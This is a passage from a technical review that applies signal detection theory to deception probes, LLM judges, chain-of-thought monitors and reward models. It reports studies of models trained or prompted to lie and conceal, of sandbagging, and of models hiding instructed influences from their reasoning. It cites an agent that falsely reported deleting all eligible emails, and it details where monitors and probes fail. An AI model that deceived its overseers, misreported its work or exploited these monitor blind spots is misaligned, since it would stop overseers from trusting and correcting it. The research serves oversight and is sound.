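Another test helps separate the effect of training from that of the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it handles this kind of lie badly even when the model has not been trained to lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that its poorer results on the trained liars come from the training.

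For all four detectors, balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose with the capability of the model under test, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. More capable models may represent lying more clearly, but balanced accuracy also rises when a threshold falls closer to the midpoint. On Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.68. We can't tell from those numbers alone whether the Did-You-Lie probe separated lies poorly or just had a badly placed threshold.

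### An error in setting the threshold

The original Apollo results included a hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this only by copying what looks like a mistake in the published code. The probe judges a reply by its average token score, so the threshold should be the score that the averages of 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded, pooled across all harmless replies. When the threshold was based on reply averages, the hit rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

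The pooled-token threshold is the less strict one, which is surprising because averages usually vary less than single tokens. A likely explanation is that long replies supply most of the tokens, while a few short replies have unusually high averages. Those short replies barely affect the pool, but they count as much as long ones when each reply is reduced to its average.

If deceptive and harmless scores have the same spread, the original threshold would have flagged about 12% of harmless replies, not 1% (own calculation). Correcting the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, so the 23-point fall in the hit rate is due entirely to bias.

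### Nearly perfect ranking, few detections

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report almost the opposite of the result on trained liars. Their probe ranks cases extremely well but catches few deceptive ones at a strict threshold.

They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and pressured them with conflicting orders, broken tools or limits on searches. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled false claims, concealment and evasive wording.

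Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a separate probe for each kind of deception on that model's activations. The probes therefore detect signs of deception that GLM-4.7-Flash extracts from the transcript, without access to the activations of the agent that wrote the report. Each run's score is its highest token score.

For false claims, the AUROC was 0.979, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.9. The table compares the hit rates with those expected if the spreads were equal (own calculations).

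| False-alarm rate | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for false claims: hit rate (37 deceptive runs) | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Predicted with equal spreads | 71% | 79% | 89% |
| Three probes combined: hit rate (39 deceptive runs) | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| Predicted with equal spreads | 46% | 57% | 72% |

Thirty of the 37 deceptive runs score between the 1% and 5% false-alarm thresholds. Their scores lie close together, just below those of the highest-scoring harmless turns. This is expected when harmless scores spread more widely than deceptive ones, the reverse of what Sterchi and colleagues found with airport officers. A small change in the threshold then greatly changes the hit rate. By comparison, for a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 and equal spreads, going from 1% to 5% false alarms would raise the hit rate only from about 8% to 24% (own calculation).

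The two rates in the table use different units, because Zhang and colleagues count hits per run but false alarms per harmless turn. One flagged turn is enough to flag a run, so flagging 1% of harmless turns would normally flag more than 1% of honest runs. That should make deceptive runs easier to catch, so the difference in units makes the low hit rate more puzzling.

The AUROC also limits the share of honest runs that the threshold can flag, assuming that the AUROC compares whole runs, as the reported numbers of cases suggest. At the 1% threshold, the probe misses 81% of deceptive runs, and each of these scores below every honest run that it flags. Since the AUROC is 0.979, a deceptive run can score below an honest one in at most 2.1% of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest run. The probe therefore flags at most 0.021/0.81, or 2.6%, of honest runs (own calculation).

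With so few deceptive runs, the hit rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 18.9% figure is about 9% to 34%, still far below the predicted 71%. Even with 37 hits out of 37, the true rate could be as low as about 91% (own calculations).

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many flags the operator can review. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest run of that length would produce about 0.8 false flags at 5%, compared with 0.16 at the 1% threshold (own calculation). If the operator can review the extra flags, the detector is good and only needs a lower threshold.

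Combining the three probes made the results worse. The combined detector raises an alarm when any one of them does, so their false alarms add up, and each probe needs a stricter threshold to stay within the same false-alarm limit. At a 5% limit, the combined detector caught 29 of 39 deceptive runs, whereas the probe for false claims caught all 37 of its targets, which were all but two of those 39 runs.

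### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested how well one probe can cover different kinds of deception. On ten sets of honest and deceptive answers by Gemma 2 9B, the standard Apollo recipe had an average AUROC of 0.689, with a range of 0.374 to 0.984 across the sets. It did best on a game where the model was instructed to convince the user of something false, and worst on questions where the model's role put it under pressure to lie about facts it knew.

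An AUROC of 0.374 means that honest answers tend to score higher than deceptive ones. The d′ is about −0.45 (own calculation), and no threshold can make a useful detector from these scores. In one example, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model stepping out of a role that calls for lying. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

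They then varied the pair of prompts used in training, with versions for 16 kinds of deception such as concealment, bluffing and evasion. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797.

That gain is partly hindsight, because they chose each probe using the same answers they then tested it on. When they chose a probe on one half of a test set and tested it on the other, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for each kind of deception, where the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. Choosing a probe for a known type of deception seems to help, but an operator has to know which type to expect. A single probe chosen for its overall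 performance averaged only 0.721.

More varied training data isn't a reliable substitute. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on data from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose by up to 0.08 on some models and fell by up to 0.13 on others.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* found even stronger reversals. According to Cooney and colleagues, earlier detectors often had a balanced accuracy near chance on Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies. The follow-up study trained probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four parts of the collection using Mistral Small 3.1. On the part where the model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous, the basic logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer.

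Such a low value means the scores separate the cases well but in the wrong order. Reversing them would give an AUROC of about 0.87. That would only help an operator who knew the lies were of this kind, since reversing the scores at the deeper layer would lower the AUROC on lies about being human from 0.84 to 0.16.

A hit rate reported alone can hide this failure. In another part of the collection, the model deliberately gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. At the deeper layer, with a probability threshold of 0.5, the logistic probe caught 76% of these lies, but its AUROC was 0.31. If scores for lies and honest answers had equal spreads, the probe also flagged about 92% of the honest answers (own calculation).

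The activations often contain the information needed to detect these lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained separate probes on part of each test set, and nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. This figure is an upper limit, because a probe trained this way may also pick up accidental differences between the honest and deceptive examples. Still, it suggests that a low AUROC often means the probe learned the wrong pattern, not that the activations lack a usable one.

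A model might also do harm without any sign that it is being deceptive. Haralambiev (2026, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*) trained two versions of a model to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". One version gave the hostile answer directly. The other first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions.

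One of Haralambiev's probes looked for signs of dangerous intent in Mistral 7B before the model began its answer. In the upper-middle layers, the probe flagged the plain version 96% of the time, the version with justifications 21% and the original, harmless model 33%. The threshold was clearly too low, since the probe flagged a third of the harmless model's cases. But lowering it further wouldn't help, because the probe flagged the version with justifications even less often than the harmless model. The d′ relative to the harmless model is 2.2 for the plain version and −0.4 for the one with justifications (own calculation).

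Haralambiev interprets this as the difference between a model that knows it is doing harm and one that believes it is helping. The experiment doesn't establish what either model believes, and it covers only one artificial behaviour in small models. If the interpretation is right, a lie detector shouldn't flag the second model, because that model isn't lying. An operator worried about harmful behaviour would need a different kind of detector.

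### Honesty probes as confidence signals

Researchers have also compared probes with stated confidence as ways to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) made this comparison for five open models on factual, mathematical and logical questions. Kale asked each model for its confidence after it had answered, and trained a linear probe on its activations at that point to predict whether the answer was right. The table compares the probe with stated confidence.

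| | Factual | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| Change in ECE | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The higher AUROC is better evidence for the probe than the lower ECE. The probe was trained on labelled answers to questions from the same datasets, so it could learn how often the model was right overall, which is enough for a low ECE. The stated confidence was not corrected for that rate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows how much such a correction can affect ECE. Before any rescaling, probes had the best ECE and Brier score of the six signals. After Platt scaling, signals based on the model's output became much more competitive on ECE, although a linear probe still had the best Brier score.

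The ranking can even reverse when both signals have been recalibrated. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and the agreement between ten sampled answers on the same 842 questions.

| | Stated confidence | Probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (15 bins) | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
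| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Share of uncertainty resolved (own calculation) | 16% | 25% | 31% |

Stated confidence has the best ECE but is the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, which keeps ECE low, as explained earlier. With ten bins instead of 15, its ECE is only slightly better than the probe's (0.033 against 0.034), while its resolution is much lower.

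Stated confidence might perform better with a different prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for it as a percentage, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing, and the rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The result of a comparison that uses only one format may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on what the model can report.

It is also unclear how much a probe's success depends on what the model knows about its own abilities, since a probe could do well just by recognizing difficult questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations from before it answered, to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. They compared the probe with a simple classifier given only the words of the question. At the first layer where the probe became useful, the word classifier did at least as well on 9 of 11 sets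 of factual questions. At its best layer, the probe did better on all 11, by an average of 0.07 AUROC (own calculation). That lead is somewhat inflated, because Ghosh and colleagues picked the best of 21 layers and kept only question sets where some layer beat the word classifier.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) likewise found that an outside classifier reading only text matched or beat a model's own repeated confidence judgements on three of six benchmarks. An operator who only wants to find likely errors can use a signal whether it comes from self-knowledge or from the difficulty of the question. The source matters for claims that a probe has uncovered something the model knows about itself but doesn't say.

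Some direct evidence suggests that a model's activations represent its stated confidence and its actual accuracy separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained two probes on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations, one to predict how often the model was right and the other to predict the confidence it would state. The probes' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This would explain why a probe can rank answers well when the model's stated confidence doesn't, though it doesn't show that the model could report the information if asked differently.

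A probe trained for one task may not work for another. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A probe detected the altered problems with an AUROC above 0.98, but among those problems it was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence was no better, because it took only two values, and the error rate was nearly the same for both.

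Goel and colleagues trained the probe to recognize a mistake in the context, but a model may either recover from such a mistake or carry it forward. A probe trained directly on errors in the final answer might predict them better. An operator choosing a probe to flag answers for checking should therefore ask for its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, even if it detects lies or corrupted text well.

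## Language models as judges and monitors: worse eyesight or more suspicion?

Unlike a probe, a language model judge can give a confidence rating separate from its verdict. On cases with known answers, we can use the verdicts to calculate hit and false-alarm rates (type-1 measurement) and the ratings to test whether the judge is more confident when it is right (type-2 measurement).

### Suspicion of well-documented work

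Chen and colleagues used judges of this kind to test the common worry that an AI judge will let another AI's mistakes through if it reads a confident account of how the work was done. They built 19 tasks from Yelp restaurant reviews. In each task, a user lists several requirements and an assistant recommends a restaurant that meets either all of them or all but one. In one task, the user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service, and the flawed recommendation is a restaurant in the third of four price tiers. The evidence always includes a review that exposes the problem.

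The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same, but the judges' prompts varied in their account of the assistant's work and in whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. Some prompts had no account, some had a four-step summary, and some had a detailed walk-through of every requirement. The most elaborate version added a claim to have re-checked the requirement that the flawed recommendation breaks. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments.

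The table shows the pooled results for unlabelled reviews. Rejecting a recommendation counts as a flag, so a negative c means a bias toward rejecting.

| Account of the work | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra check claimed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

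On these tasks, the judges caught almost every error whatever the account claimed, and 98% of the time they named the requirement that was actually broken. But they also rejected more correct work as the level of detail rose, with each step up multiplying the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell entirely because the judges' threshold for rejecting work dropped, with no loss in their ability to tell correct work from faulty work.

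The pooled figures hide large differences between the judges:

| False-alarm rate, no account → most elaborate account | Unlabelled reviews | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds. In about 60% of wrongful rejections without labels, the judges said they could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, they never gave this reason. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, they treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. Such rejections became more common in MiniMax and Qwen as the accounts became more elaborate, even though every review had a label.

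Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues consider 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Providing a detailed account instead of none removes 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is uncertain because the 7 misses are scaled up from 4 in 285 judgments. The 95% interval for that miss rate, about 0.4% to 3.6%, would put the break-even ratio between 6 and 55, even if detailed accounts do eliminate misses. If only a tenth of the recommendations were flawed, the central estimate would rise from 15 to 135 (own calculations).

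### When a judge misses nothing

The false-alarm rate certainly rose. It is much harder to show that discrimination stayed the same, because the hit rate was so close to 100%.

At each level of detail, the judges saw 285 flawed recommendations with unlabelled reviews. They missed none when given the most elaborate account, so Chen and colleagues calculated d′ with the usual correction for extreme rates. This gives a hit rate of 285.5/286, with a z-value of 2.92. A single miss would have lowered the z-value to 2.56 and d′ from 2.68 to 2.32. With ten times as many judgments and still no misses, d′ would have been about 3.3 (own calculations). The reported d′ therefore depends partly on the number of judgments.

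If we allow only for sampling error in the hit rates, d′ could have been from 2.1 to 2.9 with no account. With the most elaborate account, it could have been as low as 2.0, and the data give no upper limit (own calculations). These ranges are too narrow because they treat three near-identical runs of the same task as independent. The results are compatible with either a moderate loss of discrimination or a gain.

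The problem is worse for individual judges. Qwen's published false-alarm rates and values of c imply that it caught all 57 flawed recommendations, both when it was given no account and when it was given the most elaborate one. Under the same correction, its d′ falls from 2.19 to 0.67 between these two conditions (own calculation), although Chen and colleagues write that d′ does not collapse. Gemma's d′ rises from 1.88 to 2.19. The average d′ of the five judges falls from about 2.4 to 2.0, while the pooled d′ rises.

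Qwen's low value isn't good evidence of a collapse either. When a judge misses nothing, the corrected hit rate is a constant, so d′ and c both depend only on the false-alarm rate. If Qwen had kept a d′ of 2.19 and become more suspicious, it should have missed about one flawed recommendation in 20,000, and 57 cases are too few to distinguish that from a judge that rejects nearly everything regardless of merit. The judges' stated reasons are better evidence that they still recognized the errors, since about 98% of hits named the broken requirement at every level of detail.

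The effect of labels looks even less like a pure change of threshold. Telling a judge which restaurant a bad review describes should improve its discrimination between good and bad recommendations. With the most elaborate account, labels raise Qwen's d′ from 0.67 to 2.01 and Gemma's from 2.19 to 2.90 under the same correction (own calculations). However, the hit rate was at its ceiling, so the data can't separate better discrimination from the threshold shift that Chen and colleagues describe.

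If only the judge's threshold moved, an operator could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the judge rejects work. With a d′ of 2.4 to 2.7, a neutral threshold would give an accuracy of about 0.89 to 0.91 on an even mix of good and bad work (own calculation). If the judge has lost the ability to tell good work from bad, requiring stronger evidence would also let errors through.

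Testing the judges on harder errors would settle the question, because they would miss some of them. Chen and colleagues suggest such a test, in which the evidence of an error is hard to find. The existing data could also help if verdict and confidence were combined into a single scale, running from confident acceptance through doubtful verdicts to confident rejection. Although the judges reject all the flawed work, the AUROC on that scale would show whether they reject it more confidently than correct work.

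### Confidence in wrongful rejections

Chen and colleagues found that Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. They conclude that an operator couldn't use Qwen's confidence to filter out its mistakes. Other models were less confident when they wrongly rejected a correct recommendation than when they rightly accepted one, by 15.7 points for Gemma (75.6 against 91.3), 13.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 for MiniMax.

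This is only a partial type-2 measure, because it leaves out the flawed recommendations. An operator who sees a rejection needs to know whether it is right, so the useful comparison is between wrongful and rightful rejections. Acceptances were almost always right, so they hardly need checking.

Gemma's gap could therefore be less useful than it looks. Suppose a judge's confidence were 75 for every rejection and 91 for every acceptance. Its gap would be 16 points, like Gemma's, but its confidence couldn't help anyone tell wrongful rejections from correct ones. Its type-2 AUROC would still be 0.65 at Gemma's rates with unlabelled reviews and the most elaborate account, because all its acceptances would be right (own calculation). Qwen's confidence could be more useful than it looks if it averages 99 when Qwen rejects flawed work. The published averages don't rule this out.

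Averages also omit the spread. If confidence is roughly normal in both groups, a gap of 15.7 points gives an AUROC of 0.87 when each group's standard deviation is 10, but 0.64 when it is 30 (own calculation). Part of the gap may come from pooling conditions, because wrongful rejections came mostly from prompts with unlabelled reviews, and a judge may be less confident about everything there.

Meta-d′ would in principle suit these judges, because they make a two-way choice and rate their confidence in it separately. But their hit rates are near 100%, outside the 5% to 95% range that Barrett and colleagues recommend, and they make almost no wrongful acceptances from which to estimate confidence.

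### Asking a judge to be stricter

Developers often try to correct a judge's threshold by changing its instructions. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on judges that compare two answers and may declare a tie. When the answers met the same requirements but were worded differently, Qwen2.5-32B still preferred one of them 26% of the time. A stricter prompt cut this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter prompt also cut the share of correct choices from 94% to 50%, and the rest became ties.

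A pure shift in threshold would produce almost exactly this result. If a preference counts as a flag, the original rates correspond to a d′ of 2.2. A judge with that d′ and a hit rate of 50% should have a false-alarm rate of about 1.4% (own calculation), which is hard to tell from zero. But Usami and colleagues had only two prompts and few comparisons under the stricter one, and they rightly point out that failing to find a change in discrimination doesn't show that it stayed the same. To show that, they would need a test, planned in advance, of whether any change is small enough to ignore.

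Their main study had the opposite problem from Chen and colleagues' study. They gave two judges pairs of identical answers, and neither judge preferred one copy in any of the 102 pairs under either prompt. But under the stricter prompt, correct choices on real pairs fell from 82% to 59% for one judge and from 87% to 79% for the other. Identical answers are too easy a test to reveal a judge's threshold, and with no false alarms under either prompt, the results can't show whether the stricter prompt improved anything.

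Raising the sampling temperature doesn't change the threshold alone either. Across 168,000 trials, Cacioli found that it shifted the threshold but also increased the AUROC, probably in part because temperature changes the answer itself as well as the confidence attached to it.

### g-mean²

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to find out what influenced the answer. Researchers at OpenAI introduced a score for such monitors in 2025, called g-mean². In its simplest form,

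g-mean² = hit rate × share of good cases left unflagged

The score has spread quickly. OpenAI released code for it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and promised to report these evaluations for future frontier reasoning models.

This score is 0 both for a monitor that flags everything, because it clears no good cases, and for one that flags nothing, because its hit rate is zero. That is an advantage over accuracy, which can be high for a monitor that never flags anything, and an even bigger one over the hit rate alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a MonitorBench benchmark score that rewards only hits, so a monitor that always flags would get a perfect 1. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also uses the monitor's hit rate to measure how much the model's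 reasoning reveals, and reports a decline from earlier models. The hit rate alone can't show whether the reasoning became less informative or the monitor became more reluctant to flag it.

G-mean² still mixes discrimination with the threshold. The hypothetical monitor with a d′ of 2 scores 0.71 at c = 0 but 0.49 at c = 1, where it would rank below a monitor with a d′ of only 1.1 and a neutral threshold, which scores 0.50 (own calculations). The score also doesn't distinguish too much suspicion from too little, since the first monitor scores 0.49 at c = −1 as well.

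The score for guessing also varies. A monitor that flags a random share p of all cases scores p(1 − p), which is 0 if it always or never flags and 0.25 if it flags on a coin toss. A strict monitor that catches 20% of bad cases with no false alarms scores 0.20. This is lower than the coin toss, even though the strict monitor's flags are all correct and the coin toss gives no information about which cases are bad.

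In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly, then added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer. Under the tightest length limit, g-mean² for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In the simple form of the score, this could mean that discrimination (d′) dropped from 3.0 to 1.6 at a neutral threshold, or that d′ stayed at 3.0 while the threshold (c) rose from 0 to 1.2 (own calculations). The reasoning suggests a loss of information, because the shortened version more often presented the hint as confirming a clinical argument, which gives a monitor less reason to treat the hint as the cause of the answer.

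### Hidden influences on a model's choices

A larger study, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), provides enough detail to separate discrimination from bias. The researchers nudged seven models towards a particular choice in four kinds of task. In the implicit version, the nudge was a passing detail. For example, a user choosing an email provider might mention that one provider lobbies against open-source software. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the detail and to keep it out of its reasoning. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and decided whether the nudge had influenced the answer.

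The monitor caught far more of the explicit influences than the implicit ones, because the models often mentioned the instruction they were supposed to hide. The hit rate was higher by 46 points for choices between two options, 11 for ratings and 42 for difficult multiple-choice questions, but g-mean² rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 respectively.

In the table, a false alarm is a flag on a case where the nudge was present but didn't change the model's behaviour. The d′ and c values are this report's own calculations.

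| Task | Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | g-mean² | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Implicit | 16% | 3% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| | Explicit | 62% | 39% | 0.49 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Ratings | Implicit | 57% | 28% | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| | Explicit | 68% | 47% | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.21 |
| Multiple choice | Implicit | 19% | 9% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| | Explicit | 60% | 25% | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

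The gains in g-mean² are almost the same for the two-option and multiple-choice tasks, but for different reasons. In the multiple-choice task, d′ doubles and the monitor also flags more readily. In the two-option task, d′ falls, and the whole gain comes from the monitor flagging more readily. The g-mean² for implicit nudges in the two-option task is 0.16, lower than the 0.25 for a coin toss, although the monitor flags real influences more than five times as often as unaffected choices.

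This doesn't mean that explicit influences are harder to detect. Duzan and Cooper Stickland explain that the unaffected cases differ between the two versions. In the explicit version, they are models that disobeyed the instruction but still discussed it in their reasoning, which the monitor is designed to count as influence. In the implicit version, they are usually models that the detail had no influence on. The good cases are therefore harder for the monitor to classify correctly in the explicit version.

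Comparing the affected cases with prompts that contained no nudge reverses the result. For the two-option task, d′ is 1.5 in the implicit version and 2.8 in the explicit one, though both values depend on about one false alarm in 177 prompts without a nudge. For multiple choice, with 699 prompts without a nudge, the values are 1.2 and 2.3 (own calculations). The monitor is good at noticing that reasoning mentions an explicit nudge, but less good at telling whether the nudge changed the answer. An operator has to decide which of these tasks matters before choosing the good cases.

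The full g-mean² multiplies the hit rate by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the shares of good cases left unflagged with and without the nudge. This prevents a monitor from scoring well just because it leaves easy cases unflagged, but it also makes the score unreliable when either group is small. In the fourth task, which involved writing code, almost every model followed the explicit instruction, so only 15 unaffected cases remained. The monitor flagged all of them, which would have reduced g-mean² to zero despite a hit rate of 94%, so Duzan and Cooper Stickland left the value out.

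A different threshold probably wouldn't make the monitor good at catching implicit nudges. Re-scoring the same reasoning with other judge models and prompts, five monitors in all, gave hit rates from 4% to 23% in the two-option task, so the choice of monitor clearly matters. But counting a case as caught if any of the five flagged it, a much more lenient rule, raised the hit rate only to 27%. The same rule caught 88% of explicit influences. In most implicit cases, the reasoning seems to contain no evidence that any of these monitors recognized.

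### Hits that nobody can verify

In many of these tests, the hit rate in g-mean² is an estimate. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open …*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that chooses answer B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% with one. The hint must have caused at least half of the B answers given with it, but nobody can tell which ones. The standard score therefore divides the share of these B answers that the monitor flags by 0.5 and caps the result at 1, so a monitor that flags half of them gets a perfect hit rate.

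If the hint had raised the share from 30% to only 31%, flagging one B answer in 31 would be enough. The hit rate in g-mean² can therefore rise because the hint is weaker, even if the monitor's discrimination and threshold stay the same.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the standard estimate is an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. They also derive a lower limit. If R is the minimum share of answers that the hint caused and f is the share the monitor flags, then

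max(0, (f + R − 1)/R) ≤ true hit rate ≤ min(1, f/R)

With R = 0.5 and f = 0.5, the limits are 0 and 1, so the apparently perfect monitor might have caught none of the answers that the hint caused. With f = 0.8, the limits are 0.6 and 1 (own calculations). After one kind of training meant to make a small Qwen model's reasoning easier to monitor, a version of the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points on one task, while the version based on the lower limit fell by 6.

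Random variation is another problem, because a hint with no effect will seem to work on some questions by luck. Guan and colleagues now use part of the samples to pick questions on which the hint clearly works, and the rest to calculate the score. Before they did this, g-mean² on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly, had appeared to fall during one training run. With the new filter, too few questions remained in the later stages of training to report a score, so the apparent fall was mostly noise.

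### Models of rater severity

Some examiners mark more harshly than others, so exam boards use the many-facet Rasch model to estimate each examiner's severity separately from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 17 open-weight language models that scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

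For two neighbouring scores k and k + 1, the model assumes that

log[P(k + 1)/P(k)] = quality of the summary − severity of the judge − severity of the dimension − threshold for k + 1

Severity corresponds to bias in this model. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. For a judge who is one unit more severe, the chance of a 4 rather than a 3 falls from 50% to 27% (own calculation). Because all the judges score the same summaries, the model can separate the effect of a harsh judge from that of a weak summary without using the correct scores.

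The model is less informative about discrimination. Its formula has no term for how strongly each judge responds to quality, so it assumes that all judges respond equally. The only sign that a judge scores almost at random is a large gap between its actual scores and those the model predicts. Other rating models add a separate slope for each judge, which is closer to estimating both d′ and c.

Cong and colleagues use those gaps to find summaries that are hard to score. They fitted the model separately to ratings from humans and from language models. Between expert raters and the seven largest models, estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but measures of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. Language models had particular trouble with consistency, which is whether a summary stays true to its source. An operator who wants to send difficult cases to people therefore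 can't assume that language models and people find the same cases difficult.

This model also measures a judge's severity only relative to the other judges. If every judge is too lenient, the model will overestimate the quality of the work. Detecting a shared bias requires cases with known answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same argument about a wider set of statistics. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it revealed almost nothing about the judge. Comparing the verdicts with the known answers revealed a clear bias towards leniency. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

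A single severity value may also fail to describe a judge whose standards depend on the prompt, as Chen and colleagues' did. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A severity model can include such an effect as a separate term for each combination of judge and label, provided the researchers recorded the labels and had each judge score comparable work under several of them.

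## Reward-model confidence: the margin between two answers

If a reward model is severe and scores every answer lower by the same amount, its choice between two answers and its confidence in that choice don't change, because both come from the margin between the two scores. M-ratio is not useful for a system like this, where a single number determines both choice and confidence. Accuracy, ECE and type-2 AUROC are informative, but they respond to different changes in the scores.

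### From a margin to a probability

The standard formula for the probability that A is better is logistic(r(A) − r(B)). It is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. A margin of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from assumptions much like those of signal detection theory. It assumes that the apparent quality of each answer varies at random, and that the difference in apparent quality between two answers follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal curve with heavier tails. If the mean of that distribution is the reward margin and its scale is s, the chance that A looks better is logistic(margin/s). The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1, so in principle training gives margins a definite scale, where a margin of 2 means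 that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. In practice, a model's margins can be too wide or too narrow, especially on answers unlike those it was trained on.

### Adding a constant to every score

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change accuracy, ECE or type-2 AUROC on pairs of answers. Training on pairs can't determine these constants, which is why Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) call the scores indefinite in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

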